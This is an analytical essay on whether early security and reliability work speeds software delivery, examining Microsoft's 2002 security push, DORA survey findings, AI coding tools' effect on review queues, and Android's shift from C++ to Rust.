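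The update also slowed Longhorn. Microsoft told IT World Canada in 2004 that it had moved many Longhorn developers to Service Pack 2, which pushed Longhorn's first test version from mid-2004 to early 2005. A spokesperson quoted in InternetNews' *Microsoft Keeps Longhorn Release Schedule Obscure* (2004) gave the original date as late 2004, which would make the delay only a few months. In Redmond Channel Partner's *Security Woes Hamper Microsoft Release* (2006), Brad Goldberg, a Windows manager, said the company had thought it more important to secure existing products than to ship Vista sooner.

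Developers had to leave Longhorn to repair XP, and this is the best evidence from Microsoft's case that earlier security work could have sped up delivery. Fewer would have had to leave if XP had been more secure when it shipped. The extra security work might well have delayed XP itself, so the gain would have been in delivery speed across releases.

But it would explain only part of Longhorn's delay of more than three years. By April 2002 Longhorn had already slipped to 2004, because it had to wait for the server version and its plans were growing (Bekker, 2002, *Windows .NET Server Delays Complicate Longhorn Schedule*). Another instalment of *Programming Windows* recounts that Microsoft later scrapped its work on Longhorn and started again, while publicly blaming the service pack for the delay. A Microsoft product manager had told IT World Canada that the service pack's long-term effect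 was not "too significant". Both statements may have suited Microsoft at the time.

### Fewer security bulletins

When Microsoft fixes a vulnerability in a released product, it publishes a security bulletin. Michael Howard, one of the engineers who ran the training, compared bulletin counts in a 2004 post for Microsoft, *Security Progress at Microsoft*. His Windows figures include only bulletins rated critical or important.

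| Comparison | Without a push | After a push |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003, first 320 days of each | 40 | 9 |
| SQL Server 2000, 15 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 |
| Exchange 2000, 21 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 7 | 1 |

The drop in Windows bulletins is too large to attribute to chance. The Exchange figures are weaker evidence, because if eight bulletins were split at random between two equal periods, the later period would get one or none about once in 28 tries. The SQL Server and Exchange comparisons also follow the same product over time, so bulletins might have become rarer anyway as people found and fixed the easier vulnerabilities.

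The Windows comparison avoids that problem by using the same period after each release, but it has others. Microsoft had no "important" rating when Windows 2000 came out. Critics asked whether the two counts were comparable, and Howard replied in Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) that the company had re-rated the old bulletins under the new rules. That was the right approach, although Microsoft was judging its own product. A bulletin can also cover several vulnerabilities. Microsoft switched to monthly patches in October 2003, about halfway through the period for Windows Server 2003, which may have led it to group more fixes together.

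Bulletins also count only the vulnerabilities that someone has found. They show whether customers had fewer urgent patches to install, but not how many defects remained in the code. Part of the improvement came from shipping Windows Server 2003 with several services switched off. A vulnerability in a disabled service does less harm, but it is still in the code. In *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005), Lipner and Howard describe the results as encouraging but consider it premature to claim conclusively that their process improves security.

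The saving in repairs looks small compared with the cost of the push. Windows Server 2003 had 31 fewer serious bulletins than Windows 2000 in the first 320 days. Dividing the cost of the halt by 31 gives about 45 person-years, or more than $3 million, for each bulletin avoided. A typical patch would be unlikely to take that much work. This figure overstates the cost per bulletin because the push also improved Windows XP and later versions, and the benefit continued after day 320. However, it leaves out the repairs made after the halt. The push may still have been well worth the money, given the damage worms did to Microsoft's customers and reputation, but avoiding that damage is not a saving in development effort.

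### How much of the cost came from being late

Lipner and Howard call the timing of the push a "historical accident". Windows Server 2003 was almost complete when Microsoft decided on the push, so teams had two months to do work they should have spread over the whole project. If a threat model exposed a weak design, developers had to change and retest finished code. Some of the effort therefore went into security itself, and some was needed only because the work came late. Nobody can separate the two, because Microsoft never built a version of Windows Server 2003 with the work done early, or one without it.

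Some of the late work was useful in its own right, because a review near the end covers the code that customers will get, including old code that nobody has changed for years. For this reason Microsoft kept a late push in the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), the company-wide process it formalised in January 2004.

The SDL moves most of the other work earlier. A security adviser joins each product team during planning. The team makes its threat models during design, and uses static analysis and code reviews during coding. Testers also fuzz programs, which means feeding them malformed input to see whether they fail. Two to six months before completion, a separate security team conducts a Final Security Review. If the reviewers find a pattern of vulnerabilities, the product team has to return to the earlier work that should have caught them.

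Products must pass that review before release, so early work under the SDL can prevent a delay at the end, though a firm without such a requirement might still ship first. Lipner and Howard believe that the benefits of the SDL outweigh its costs. They cite fewer patches and more satisfied customers, but do not claim that products ship sooner.

In his July 2002 email, Gates wrote that the new processes should "speed up the development process for new products and services". Longhorn, the next major version of Windows, was years late, but it had too many other problems to be a fair test. The first service pack for Windows Server 2003 is a more favourable example. Rodriguez, who managed it, reports that the first test version shipped on schedule in September 2003 and that a near-final version in February 2005 was one day late. However, this is a manager's account of a successful project, and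 the later dates came from a plan announced only in July 2004. It suggests that the reviewed code was stable enough to plan around, but not that the work went faster than it would have without the push.

### Estimates of the added effort

The two-month halt took about 5 per cent of the roughly three years between Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003. Most general estimates of how much security adds to development are much higher. Elaine Venson, a researcher at the University of Southern California, collected these estimates with Barry Boehm and others. Venson and colleagues found in *Costing Secure Software Development* (2019) that few studies of software cost dealt with security.

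Boehm and Venson (2020) compare five cost models in *Costs of Secure Software Development*. The first five rows of the table give the ratio of effort at each model's highest security level to effort at its lowest. The last row comes from their own study of experts.

| Estimate | Highest ÷ lowest | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Extended function points, 2010 | 1.05 (product size) | Practices from a survey of developers |
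| COCOMO II security extension, 2003 | 1.86 | Expert judgement |
| Weapon systems, 2014 | 1.87 | Expert judgement and 73 data points |
| Secure operating systems, 2015 | 3.75 | Expert judgement, one case study |
| COSECMO, 2008 | 31.25 | Expert judgement, two inputs from a company |
| Boehm and Venson, 2020 | 3.7 (median), 10.3 (mean) | 17 experts, then 14 |

The models define their levels differently, which explains some of the spread. COSECMO's highest level, for example, is a certification grade that very few commercial products would need. Boehm and Venson concluded that nobody had properly validated any of the models with industry data.

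For their own estimate, described in Boehm and Venson (2020), in *Secure Software Development Levels and Costs*, they recruited experts from a software security group on LinkedIn. The experts gave estimates, saw a summary of everyone's answers and could then revise their own. They estimated a separate ratio for each of three groups of practices, and the medians multiply to

1.5 (requirements and design) × 1.4 (coding and tools) × 1.75 (testing and review) ≈ 3.7

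The mean is almost three times as high because a few experts gave very large numbers. At the highest level, the experts also expected security features, such as encryption and access control, to enlarge the program by a median of 67.5 per cent. If effort grows in proportion to size, the two effects together multiply effort by about six (3.7 × 1.675). At that extreme level, a dedicated science team invents new attacks to test the design. At the first level above the baseline, the median expected increase in size was 10 per cent.

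These ratios are estimates of added development effort, and they do not subtract the patches and emergency repairs that a team avoids after release. Even a ratio of 3.7 would therefore not prove that security work adds more effort than it saves. Most of these ratios are opinions, whereas a model fitted to the total hours of real projects would at least account for rework avoided before release.

Boehm and Venson also surveyed 110 practitioners in 29 countries. One complained that people treat security as something to add once programming is finished, "so it happens to delay the project a lot". That matches what happened to Windows Server 2003. But Boehm and Venson's diagram of the trade-off lists better time to market as a benefit of doing less security work, and reduced total cost as a benefit of doing more.

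## The DORA surveys on speed and stability

Microsoft's release dates come from one company, whereas DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) surveys thousands of people about how often their teams release software and how often the releases fail. It grew out of a survey that the software company Puppet launched in 2012, and it has been part of Google Cloud since 2018. Its best-known finding is that fast teams also tend to be stable. This finding concerns sustained delivery speed, and it would support early security and reliability work if that work is what makes those teams stable.

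### The five measures

DORA now uses five measures, which its lead, Nathen Harvey, explains in *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*. Three describe throughput, or how many changes reach users over a period, and two describe instability, or how often deployments go wrong. Deploying a change means putting it into the live system, which engineers call production.

| Measure | Definition | Group |
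|---|---|---|
| Change lead time | Time from committing a change to the shared code to running it in production | Throughput |
| Deployment frequency | Number of deployments in a period | Throughput |
| Failed deployment recovery time | Time to recover from a deployment that needs immediate attention | Throughput |
| Change fail rate | Share of deployments that need immediate attention, such as a rollback or an urgent repair | Instability |
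| Deployment rework rate | Share of deployments that are unplanned responses to an incident | Instability |

DORA measures lead time from when a developer commits a change. If a team spends two weeks on a threat model and then ships the code an hour after committing it, its lead time is one hour. DORA's measures can therefore include the benefits of early design work but omit most of the time it takes. They also don't cover time to first release.

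DORA counted recovery time as part of stability in 2016 but now counts it as part of throughput, so "fast and stable" means something slightly different in different years.

### How DORA turns answers into findings

Puppet and DORA's *2016 State of DevOps Report* surveyed more than 4,600 technical professionals. Since nobody has a list of everyone who works in software delivery, the researchers advertised the survey online and asked people to pass it on. They acknowledged that this probably limited the sample to organisations already familiar with DevOps. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) had nearly 5,000 respondents. DORA recruited some through a panel, partly to reach people its other channels tend to miss.

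Respondents choose from ranges such as "between one day and one week". Researchers then use cluster analysis to find groups of respondents with similar answers. In 2016 they found three groups, which they named high, medium and low performers.

They also fit statistical models of which practices go with which outcomes. In a simplified example from the 2025 report, the outcome is how effective people feel at work:

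effectiveness = b₀ + b₁ (AI adoption) + b₂ (experience) + b₃ (resources) + b₄ (stable priorities)

The coefficient b₁ estimates the difference in effectiveness between a person with higher AI adoption and a person with lower adoption who are alike in the other three respects. The model cannot adjust for factors it omits, such as how hard the product is to change.

### Fast teams in 2016

The table gives the typical answers of the three groups in the 2016 survey.

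| | High performers | Medium performers | Low performers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments | Several a day | Weekly to monthly | Monthly to every six months |
| Lead time | Under an hour | A week to a month | One to six months |
| Recovery time | Under an hour | Under a day | Under a day |
| Changes that fail | 0–15% | 31–45% | 16–30% |

Puppet and DORA reported that high performers deployed 200 times as often as low performers, with lead times 2,555 times shorter. These multiples are much less precise than they look. The lead-time multiple comes from counting every low performer as taking three and a half months (2,555 hours) and every high performer as taking one hour. Low performers actually reported lead times of one to six months, so the ratio could be anything from 730 to 4,380 even if every high performer took exactly an hour.

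The high performers were the fastest and most stable group. But medium performers deployed more often than low performers and had a higher share of failed changes. Judging by this table, a slow team that sped up a little might have expected more failures.

Part of the high performers' advantage may come from releasing fewer changes at a time. If each change has a probability p of causing a failure and a deployment contains n changes, then

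share of deployments that fail = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one change in 100 causes a failure, a team that deploys each change separately has a change fail rate of 1 per cent, while a team that deploys 50 changes together has a rate of 39 per cent, even though their code is equally good. This difference disappears if respondents count individual changes instead of deployments, and the wording of the survey question allows either.

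An advantage of small deployments is that if one contains a single change and something breaks, the team knows what to withdraw. Harvey recommends making every change as small as possible for this kind of reason. But a team can follow that advice without doing any more security or reliability work early on.

### Time spent on security problems

In the 2016 survey, high performers also spent 50 per cent less time fixing security issues than low performers did. Puppet and DORA attributed this to building security into daily work instead of adding it at the end.

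The comparison doesn't establish that reason. The researchers defined high performers by their speed and stability, not by how early they worked on security. A high performer might spend less time on security issues because it has a newer product, fewer attackers or a lower standard for what needs fixing. In terms of the break-even rule, the figure is an estimate of the late repairs avoided, and it leaves out the time that teams spent on early security work.

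The figures for all unplanned work and rework are more complete because they cover the whole working week. High performers spent 21 per cent of their time on such work and 49 per cent on new work such as features, while low performers spent 27 and 38 per cent. In a 40-hour week, high performers therefore had 4.4 more hours for new work. They spent 2.4 fewer hours on unplanned work and rework, and two fewer on meetings, routine maintenance and other tasks. If early security checks contributed, they probably account for only part of the 2.4 hours, since rework has many causes besides security.

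The statistical model cannot isolate security's share of the effect because security is one of five components in its "continuous delivery" score, alongside automated testing and deployment, version control, good test data and frequent merging of code. Higher combined scores were associated with less rework and fewer failed changes. A team that added security reviews but none of the other practices might see no such benefit.

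Based on these findings, Puppet and DORA recommend reviewing the security of every major feature while "ensuring that the security review process does not slow down development". This advice also assumes that a firm can do both, but a manager would want to know whether that is true.

In a later survey by Puppet, CircleCI and Splunk, the *2019 State of DevOps Report* (2019), respondents were less confident about security at firms that had not integrated it into delivery. The gap may reflect a real difference in protection, but putting effort into security may also make people feel more confident.

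### From correlation to advice

In 2025 DORA sorted respondents into seven groups, using burnout, friction at work and product performance as well as speed and stability. Two of the groups, which made up 40 per cent of respondents, did well on both speed and stability. DORA called this powerful evidence that the trade-off between them is "a myth".

That conclusion doesn't follow, because every team can face a trade-off even if the fastest teams are also the most stable. Suppose a team's results depend on its general ability, a, and on how strongly it favours speed over caution, e:

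speed = a + e

stability = a − e

Each team then gives up one unit of stability for every unit of speed it gains by being less cautious. If a and e vary independently between teams, the covariance, which is positive when two things tend to rise together, is

cov(speed, stability) = var(a) − var(e)

The correlation between speed and stability across teams is positive whenever teams differ more in ability than in caution. A survey would then find that fast teams are stable, but a manager who told one of them to hurry would still get more failures.

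DORA's own surveys hint at such a trade-off. In 2017, low performers reported deploying more often and with shorter lead times than low performers had a year earlier, but also more failures and slower recovery. Different people answer each year, so these were not necessarily the same teams. Even so, Puppet and DORA's *2017 State of DevOps Report* (2017) suggests that pressure to deploy faster had led low performers to neglect quality, which made their software less stable.

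The seven groups in the 2025 survey also do not fit the headline finding neatly. One group, with 15 per cent of respondents, was stable and produced good work but had fairly low throughput. Another, with 7 per cent, had low throughput and high instability, yet DORA cites it as a warning against "speed without stability".

Differences between products may explain much of the pattern. A small web application is easier to deploy daily than an old banking system, and reversing a failed deployment may be easier too. Harvey warns that comparing a mobile app with a mainframe can mislead, but the surveys combine very different kinds of software in one analysis. Measuring one product over time, or comparing parts of the same system, avoids much of this problem. Google's Android engineers took a similar approach when they used DORA's measures to compare C++ and Rust code.

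Cause and effect may also run in the opposite direction. A team with few failures has more time for new changes, and its managers have less reason to demand approvals. Stability would then increase speed, which would still be a reason to do reliability work in general. But a third factor, such as a company's wealth, could explain both the speed and the security reviews.

### One person answering every question

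Each respondent reports both their team's practices and its results. Someone who likes the team may give favourable answers to both, creating a correlation even if the practices make no difference. In 2016, high performers were 2.2 times as likely as low performers to recommend their organisation as a great place to work. Good delivery may explain that difference, but people who are happy at work may also remember fewer failures.

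This bias affects some questions less than others. Most developers probably know whether their team deploys daily or monthly, but fewer can accurately recall what percentage of changes caused problems, so stability is harder to measure than speed. DORA cites METR's trial, in which developers misjudged their own speed.

Puppet and DORA once checked their performance groups against an outside measure, market capitalisation. In the 2014 survey, just over 1,000 respondents named their employers, and the researchers looked up the results of 355 publicly traded companies. Those with high-performing teams had 50 per cent higher market capitalisation over three years than those with lower-performing teams. This comparison doesn't rely on the same person to report both team performance and company results. However, successful companies can spend more on engineering, and respondents chose whether to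 name their employers. The researchers also report that all these companies outperformed the S&P 500 share index, which suggests an unusual sample.

DORA does not publish the individual survey answers, so outsiders cannot check whether a different grouping or model would change the findings. The 2025 report includes a worked example of its analysis code, which helps readers learn the method, but the example uses invented data and so cannot be used to test the results.

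DORA answers some of these objections in the same report. It diagrams its causal assumptions so that people can dispute them, and it describes its results as comparisons subject to the limits of observational data. It calls the survey "a snapshot, not a video" and advises readers to run their own experiments. These answers are sensible, but the report's summary also says that AI adoption "now improves" throughput and that certain practices are "proven" to increase its benefits. A survey taken at one point in time cannot establish those claims.

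### When AI made coding faster

AI coding tools provide a test of what happens when developers write code faster while the rest of delivery changes more slowly. In DORA's 2024 survey, a 25 per cent increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5 per cent less throughput and 7.2 per cent more instability. In 2025, higher adoption was associated with more throughput but still with more instability, which Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summed up as better throughput, often with a loss of stability. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the trade-off between speed and stability is a myth.

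The size of the change from 2024 to 2025 is unclear. Harvey told TechTarget that DORA had measured the outcomes differently in 2025, and that the change was "not a huge improvement". The 2025 figures are in standard deviations, so they can't be directly compared with the 2024 percentages.

DORA's measure of AI adoption combines how often people use AI, how much they rely on it and how much they trust its output. Someone whose AI-written code works well will presumably trust the tool more and so count as a heavier adopter. This could make AI look better for throughput than it is. The same bias makes the result on instability more convincing, because respondents who trusted AI more also reported more failures.

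DORA also tested whether faster delivery makes failures less harmful, for example because teams can repair them sooner. It found no sign of this. Instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout, regardless of how much people used AI.

### Evidence from logs

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used a company's records instead of asking people about their speed. The records covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they are merged into the main code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had told developers to use AI to double their output, measured by the number of merged pull requests, within a year.

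Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting it, relative to colleagues in the same months. Their preferred estimate was that adoption multiplied output by about 1.5. AI may or may not have caused the rest, which occurred across all developers at once. Pull requests also became larger, which is evidence that developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

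The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results look better than DORA's on instability, but the two measure different things. Developers may quickly repair a change that causes an outage instead of reversing it, and the study had no data on outages. A vulnerability that nobody notices leads to neither a repair nor a reversal.

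DORA's change fail rate and the share of reversals can also stay flat while the number of problems grows. The company's developers submitted 3.1 times as many pull requests in total, so a constant share would mean 3.1 times as many reversals. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than those for features. The researchers could not tell whether these fixed old defects or new ones.

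Whether delivery got faster depends on the measure. The number of merged changes doubled, but the time from a developer's first commit to the merge increased. After adjusting for author, month and size, AI-written changes took 22 per cent longer to go from first commit to merge than other changes. DORA counts both deployment frequency and lead time as throughput, but AI can improve one and worsen the other.

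Much of the extra code does not seem to reach users quickly. CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for software teams, analysed more than 22 million runs from August 2026. According to *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), builds were failing less often than at the start of the year, but most teams were not shipping faster. Activity on feature branches, where developers keep unfinished work, had risen by 40 per cent since the first quarter. CircleCI sells services for handling such work, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

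Averages can also hide how few teams benefit. *Don't Panic* (Meiss, 2026) presents earlier CircleCI figures in which runs rose by 59 per cent in a year. Almost all the increase came from the top 5 per cent of teams, while the median team gained 4 per cent. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found a similar gap between writing code and releasing it, with AI raising coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent.

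### Whether review now limits delivery

If developers produce changes faster than colleagues can review them, the changes wait. Harvey (2026), in *AI is an Amplifier*, lists code review among the bottlenecks that engineering leaders need to address. DORA does not appear to have published an annual report for 2026, so it has no newer survey results on this. In May, it did publish a report on the financial return from AI. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), that report predicts that productivity will dip for one to three months before output rises.

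A simple model of queues shows why a bottleneck could make early work more valuable. Suppose a reviewer can handle c changes a week and developers submit a changes a week. If changes arrive at random and review times vary randomly around their average, then

average time at review = 1 ÷ (c − a) weeks

A reviewer who needs an average of 24 minutes per change can handle 100 changes in a 40-hour week. If an early automatic check removes enough small defects to shorten each review by a tenth, the reviewer can handle 111.

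| Changes submitted per week | Average time at review | With the early check |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2.0 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 95 | 8.0 hours | 2.5 hours |

In both rows the check saves the reviewer only 2.4 minutes per change. But each change finishes about 40 minutes sooner when the reviewer is fairly busy and five and a half hours sooner when the reviewer is nearly overloaded. At 105 changes a week, the queue would grow indefinitely without the check. Early work can thus shorten delivery a great deal even if the cost-escalation ratio is close to 1.

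This works only if the check takes little of the same reviewer's time. If reviewers have to dismiss a scanner's false alarms, as they did at Tencent, the scanner could lengthen the queue instead of shortening it.

Reviewers at the company in the study by He and colleagues were under this kind of pressure. The number of people reviewing code grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each doubled. AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to the merge, but they did not go through more rounds of review. In contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people needed 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-generated code.

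However, the company let more changes through without human review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Open-source projects seem to skip review as well. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people together with AI closed without an explicit review.

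If a firm lets changes skip human review, early security and reliability work saves no time waiting for reviewers. It may still matter more than it did with human review, because fewer people will catch defects later. Fewer defects would then reach production, but this would speed up delivery only if those defects would otherwise have interrupted developers.

Some firms are also strengthening the checks that come after a merge. Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled with AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). The company responded by changing its testing, its monitoring of live systems and its capacity for rollbacks. A quick rollback limits the harm from a defect found late, which reduces the benefit of finding it early. Rollbacks help much less with vulnerabilities, because an attacker may find the flaw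 before the team knows to roll back the change.

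## Android's move from C++ to Rust

Google has applied measures like DORA's to changes within one product, the Android operating system. Its engineers used to write the low-level parts mainly in C++ and now write much of the new code in Rust, a language that prevents a common class of vulnerability. They adopted Rust for security, but *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that Rust changes also spent less time in review and failed less often than C++ changes.

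### How Rust prevents memory errors

A C++ program can easily read or write the wrong part of its memory. Suppose a programmer reserves space for 100 bytes and a message of 150 bytes arrives. If the program doesn't check the length, it writes the last 50 bytes over whatever lies next to that space. An attacker who chooses those bytes may be able to take control of the program. A program can also keep using memory after releasing it, when another part of the program may have stored something else there. Vulnerabilities like these are called memory-safety vulnerabilities.

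A compiler translates source code into a form that a machine can run. Rust's compiler enforces strict rules of "ownership" and "borrowing", according to Google's post about its file-sharing feature Quick Share. Each piece of data has one owner, and the program frees the memory when the owner no longer exists. Other code may borrow the data, but it can't keep it after the owner is gone or read it while something else is changing it. Code that breaks these rules does not compile. The length of every future message can't be known when the code is compiled, so a Rust program checks lengths as it runs and stops if the data would not fit.

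Developers therefore learn of most memory errors while writing the code, without a separate review or scan. They also can't ignore a compiler error the way Facebook's developers ignored overnight reports from a scanner. In the break-even rule, the time spent on the check consists of learning Rust, waiting for slower builds and changing code the compiler rejects. Some of that time is wasted, because the compiler also rejects correct code that it cannot prove safe.

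Some tasks, such as controlling hardware, need operations that the compiler can't verify. Developers put these operations in blocks marked "unsafe", which contain about 4 per cent of Android's Rust code.

### Google's comparison

Rust changes needed about 20 per cent fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25 per cent less time in code review. Medium and large Rust changes were rolled back about a quarter as often as C++ ones.

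Google took several steps to make the comparison fair. It sorted changes into four size classes, since larger changes take longer to review. Rust code is slightly denser, so a Rust change does a little more than a C++ change of the same length, and comparing by length if anything favours C++. Google counted only changes by its own Android platform developers, many of whom write both languages. It also tracked the results from 2023 to 2025 to see whether they lasted. By 2025 Android was adding slightly more net new code in Rust than in C++, so neither group was small.

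The gap in revisions has been consistent since 2023. The gap in review time widened between 2023 and 2024, and Vander Stoep suspects this is because the team had become more experienced with Rust. The review-time gap appears mainly in the largest size class. In the other three, Rust's review times were similar to those of C++ or slightly shorter, so a developer who makes mostly small changes may notice little difference.

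Vander Stoep calls the gains in code review modest and considers rollbacks more important. A rollback can require a new build and an investigation, and it can hold up other teams. These effects relate to how quickly teams deliver software over time, but Google did not report whether any version of Android shipped earlier because of Rust.

### New components and old ones

Google did not randomly assign developers or components to languages. Teams may tend to choose Rust for new components, while more of the C++ work involves years-old code. Less software depends on a new component, so a change to it is less likely to break something, and reviewers have less to check.

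This difference could explain the whole result. Suppose developers roll back 4 per cent of changes to old components and 1 per cent of changes to new ones, whatever the language. If all the C++ changes were to old components and all the Rust changes to new ones, Rust's rollback rate would be a quarter of C++'s even though the language had no effect. Rust could even make rollbacks slightly more likely and still show the lower rate. Sorting changes by size does not correct for this.

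Google says it focused on new and actively developed code, which should reduce the age difference between the Rust and C++ code, but a C++ component under active development may still be ten years old. The trend over time is better evidence in Rust's favour, because Rust's overall rollback rate kept falling. If newness were the main explanation, the rate for the first Rust components should have risen as they aged and more code came to depend on them. However, developers were also adding new Rust components, which may have kept the average age low.

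Differences in skill between Rust and C++ developers are less of a worry, because many developers write both languages. Adjusting for these differences would probably shrink the effect of Rust but not reverse it. Google could account for both skill and component age by comparing Rust and C++ changes made by the same developers in components of similar age.

The charts of review time and rollbacks have no units, so they show which language did better but not the absolute size of the benefit. For example, a fall in the rollback rate from 4 to 1 per cent would avoid 30 rollbacks per thousand changes, while a fall from 0.4 to 0.1 per cent would avoid three.

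### Time spent writing and learning

Review time, revisions and rollbacks don't include the time a developer spends writing a change before submitting it. If Rust's strict compiler moves work from review to writing, reviews could get shorter while the whole job takes longer.

Suppose a C++ change takes eight hours to write and two hours of work in review. Two per cent of changes cause a rollback, which costs 20 hours of work, or an average of 0.4 hours per change. If Rust saves a quarter of the review work and three-quarters of the rollback work, the saving is

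0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.8 hours

Rust then saves effort only if it adds less than 48 minutes, or 10 per cent, to the time spent writing code. It could therefore increase total effort even if all of Google's figures are correct.

Google has some evidence that writing Rust isn't slower. Lars Bergstrom, a director of engineering on the Android team, said in a 2024 talk that in every case, services rewritten from C++ into Rust took less than half the effort to build and maintain. But people who rewrite a system already know what it has to do, so they might have saved time in any language. Rewriting systems from Go, another language Google uses, into Rust took about as long as writing them in Go had, with teams of about the same size, according to ITPro's *Google devs ditched C++ for Rust*.

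These two results limit how much of the saving can be due to Rust itself. If rewriting alone cuts effort by 40 per cent, Rust takes at least 17 per cent less effort than C++ (0.5 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.83) but about 67 per cent more than Go (1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67). Rust would be slower than C++ only if rewriting alone saved more than half the effort. Rewriting seems unlikely to save that much on every system, although it might come close on a tangled old service.

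Learning Rust also takes time. Google surveyed developers who had used it in 2022, and its *Rust fact vs. fiction* (2023) reports that more than two-thirds felt confident contributing to Rust code within two months. Just over half were as productive as in their other languages within four months, while almost a third said they had not yet become as productive, according to ITPro. Slow builds were the most common complaint, and only just over 40 per cent found build speed acceptable. Google acknowledges that the survey included more enthusiastic early adopters than it would like, so other developers might take longer to learn.

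Whether learning Rust saves time overall depends on how long a team keeps using it. Suppose a developer works at half speed for four months and so loses two months of work. If Rust then saves 5 per cent of working time, the developer recovers the loss after 40 months; if it saves 20 per cent, after 10 months. A start-up that plans to release its first product in six months would probably ship later if its developers had to learn Rust. For Android, which Google expects to maintain for many years, training and the slow early period are more likely to reduce the gain than to reverse it. Google's comparison begins in 2023, about four years after the Android team started moving new code to memory-safe languages, and does not count any time lost in those years.

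A small comparison outside Google suggests that the early period need not be slow. *Embedded Rust or C Firmware?* (Thapa, Alfonso and colleagues, 2026) compares two teams that wrote the same program for a sensor device from the chipmaker STMicroelectronics, one in C, the language C++ is based on, and the other in Rust. Both delivered a working version in about six weeks, although the Rust team was much less experienced and relied on newer tools. However, both had the same deadline, so the study cannot show which team could have finished first, and it did not compare defects.

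Both teams then spent about four weeks improving performance. The Rust team reduced its program from 118,236 to 84,100 bytes in ten rounds of changes, but it was still about 10 per cent larger than the C version. Thapa and colleagues thought the team could have avoided some of this work by first studying how Rust handles tasks that wait for one another. As in Boehm's data, a decision about the program's structure caused much of the rework, and Rust's compiler did not prevent this kind of mistake.

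### The thousandfold fall in vulnerabilities

Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code. The Rust figure is based on one vulnerability in roughly 5 million lines, a buffer overflow in the unsafe Rust code of an image-reading component. Google fixed it before any public release.

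One case is very little data, but chance alone can't explain such a large gap. Even if the expected number of cases were 5.6, there would be only about a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing one case or none, and 5.6 cases would be 1.1 per million lines, about 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++.

A bigger problem is that the Rust code is young, so people have had less time to find its vulnerabilities. If vulnerabilities take an average of four years to surface and the code is two years old, about 39 per cent would have surfaced by now. Correcting for this would raise Rust's vulnerability density by a factor of about 2.5. Rust would still be far ahead, but by less than a thousandfold.

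Several vulnerabilities have since been reported in the Rust version of Binder, the driver that passes messages between parts of Android. It's FOSS's *The First Rust CVE in Linux Kernel Only Makes Your System Crash* describes one that could crash the system but not let an attacker take it over. OSV's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025) traces it to an unsafe operation and rates its severity at 7.8 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43434* describes another that could help an attacker gain extra privileges when combined with a further vulnerability. NIST's *CVE-2026-64466* (2026) records a third. Even if all three were memory-safety vulnerabilities in the same 5 million lines, the density would rise only to 0.8 per million lines.

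### Why Google leaves most old code alone

Memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 76 per cent of all Android vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024 and below 20 per cent in 2025. Their number also fell, from 223 in 2019 (The Hacker News, 2025) to 36 in 2024, as estimated by Google. These figures imply that other vulnerabilities rose from about 70 to 114, which accounts for some of the fall in share. Had they stayed at 70, the memory-safety share in 2024 would have been about 34 per cent, so most of the fall came from a drop in memory-safety vulnerabilities. Rust and other memory-safe languages may not explain all of that drop, because Google was also making its C and C++ code safer.

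Most of Android's code was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) explains how vulnerabilities could fall so far without a complete rewrite. People gradually find and fix the vulnerabilities in existing code, so fewer remain as it ages. If L is the average time a vulnerability survives, the share left after t years is

share left = e^(−t/L)

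If vulnerabilities last 2.5 years on average, as Google observed in Android and its browser project Chromium, five-year-old code has 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. If they last about 4.1 years, as a study of open-source projects found, it has 3.4 times fewer. Rewriting a five-year-old component in Rust would therefore remove only about a seventh to a third as many vulnerabilities as writing the same amount of new code in Rust would prevent. The rewrite would also take time and might introduce new defects.

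Google simulated a code base that doubles every six years while its developers gradually switch languages over ten years. In the simulation, vulnerabilities fell even though the amount of memory-unsafe code kept growing. The advantage for delivery speed is that developers don't have to stop work on new features to convert old ones. But old and new code have to work together, which requires extra tools. Google gave the Rust Foundation $1 million to help with this.

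The open-source figure comes from *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022), which studied 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 projects. The average lifetime ranged from about two years in Chromium to almost nine in Tcpdump, a tool that records network traffic, and was about seven in OpenSSL. At OpenSSL's rate, five-year-old code would still have half as many vulnerabilities per line as new code, which makes the case for leaving old code alone much weaker.

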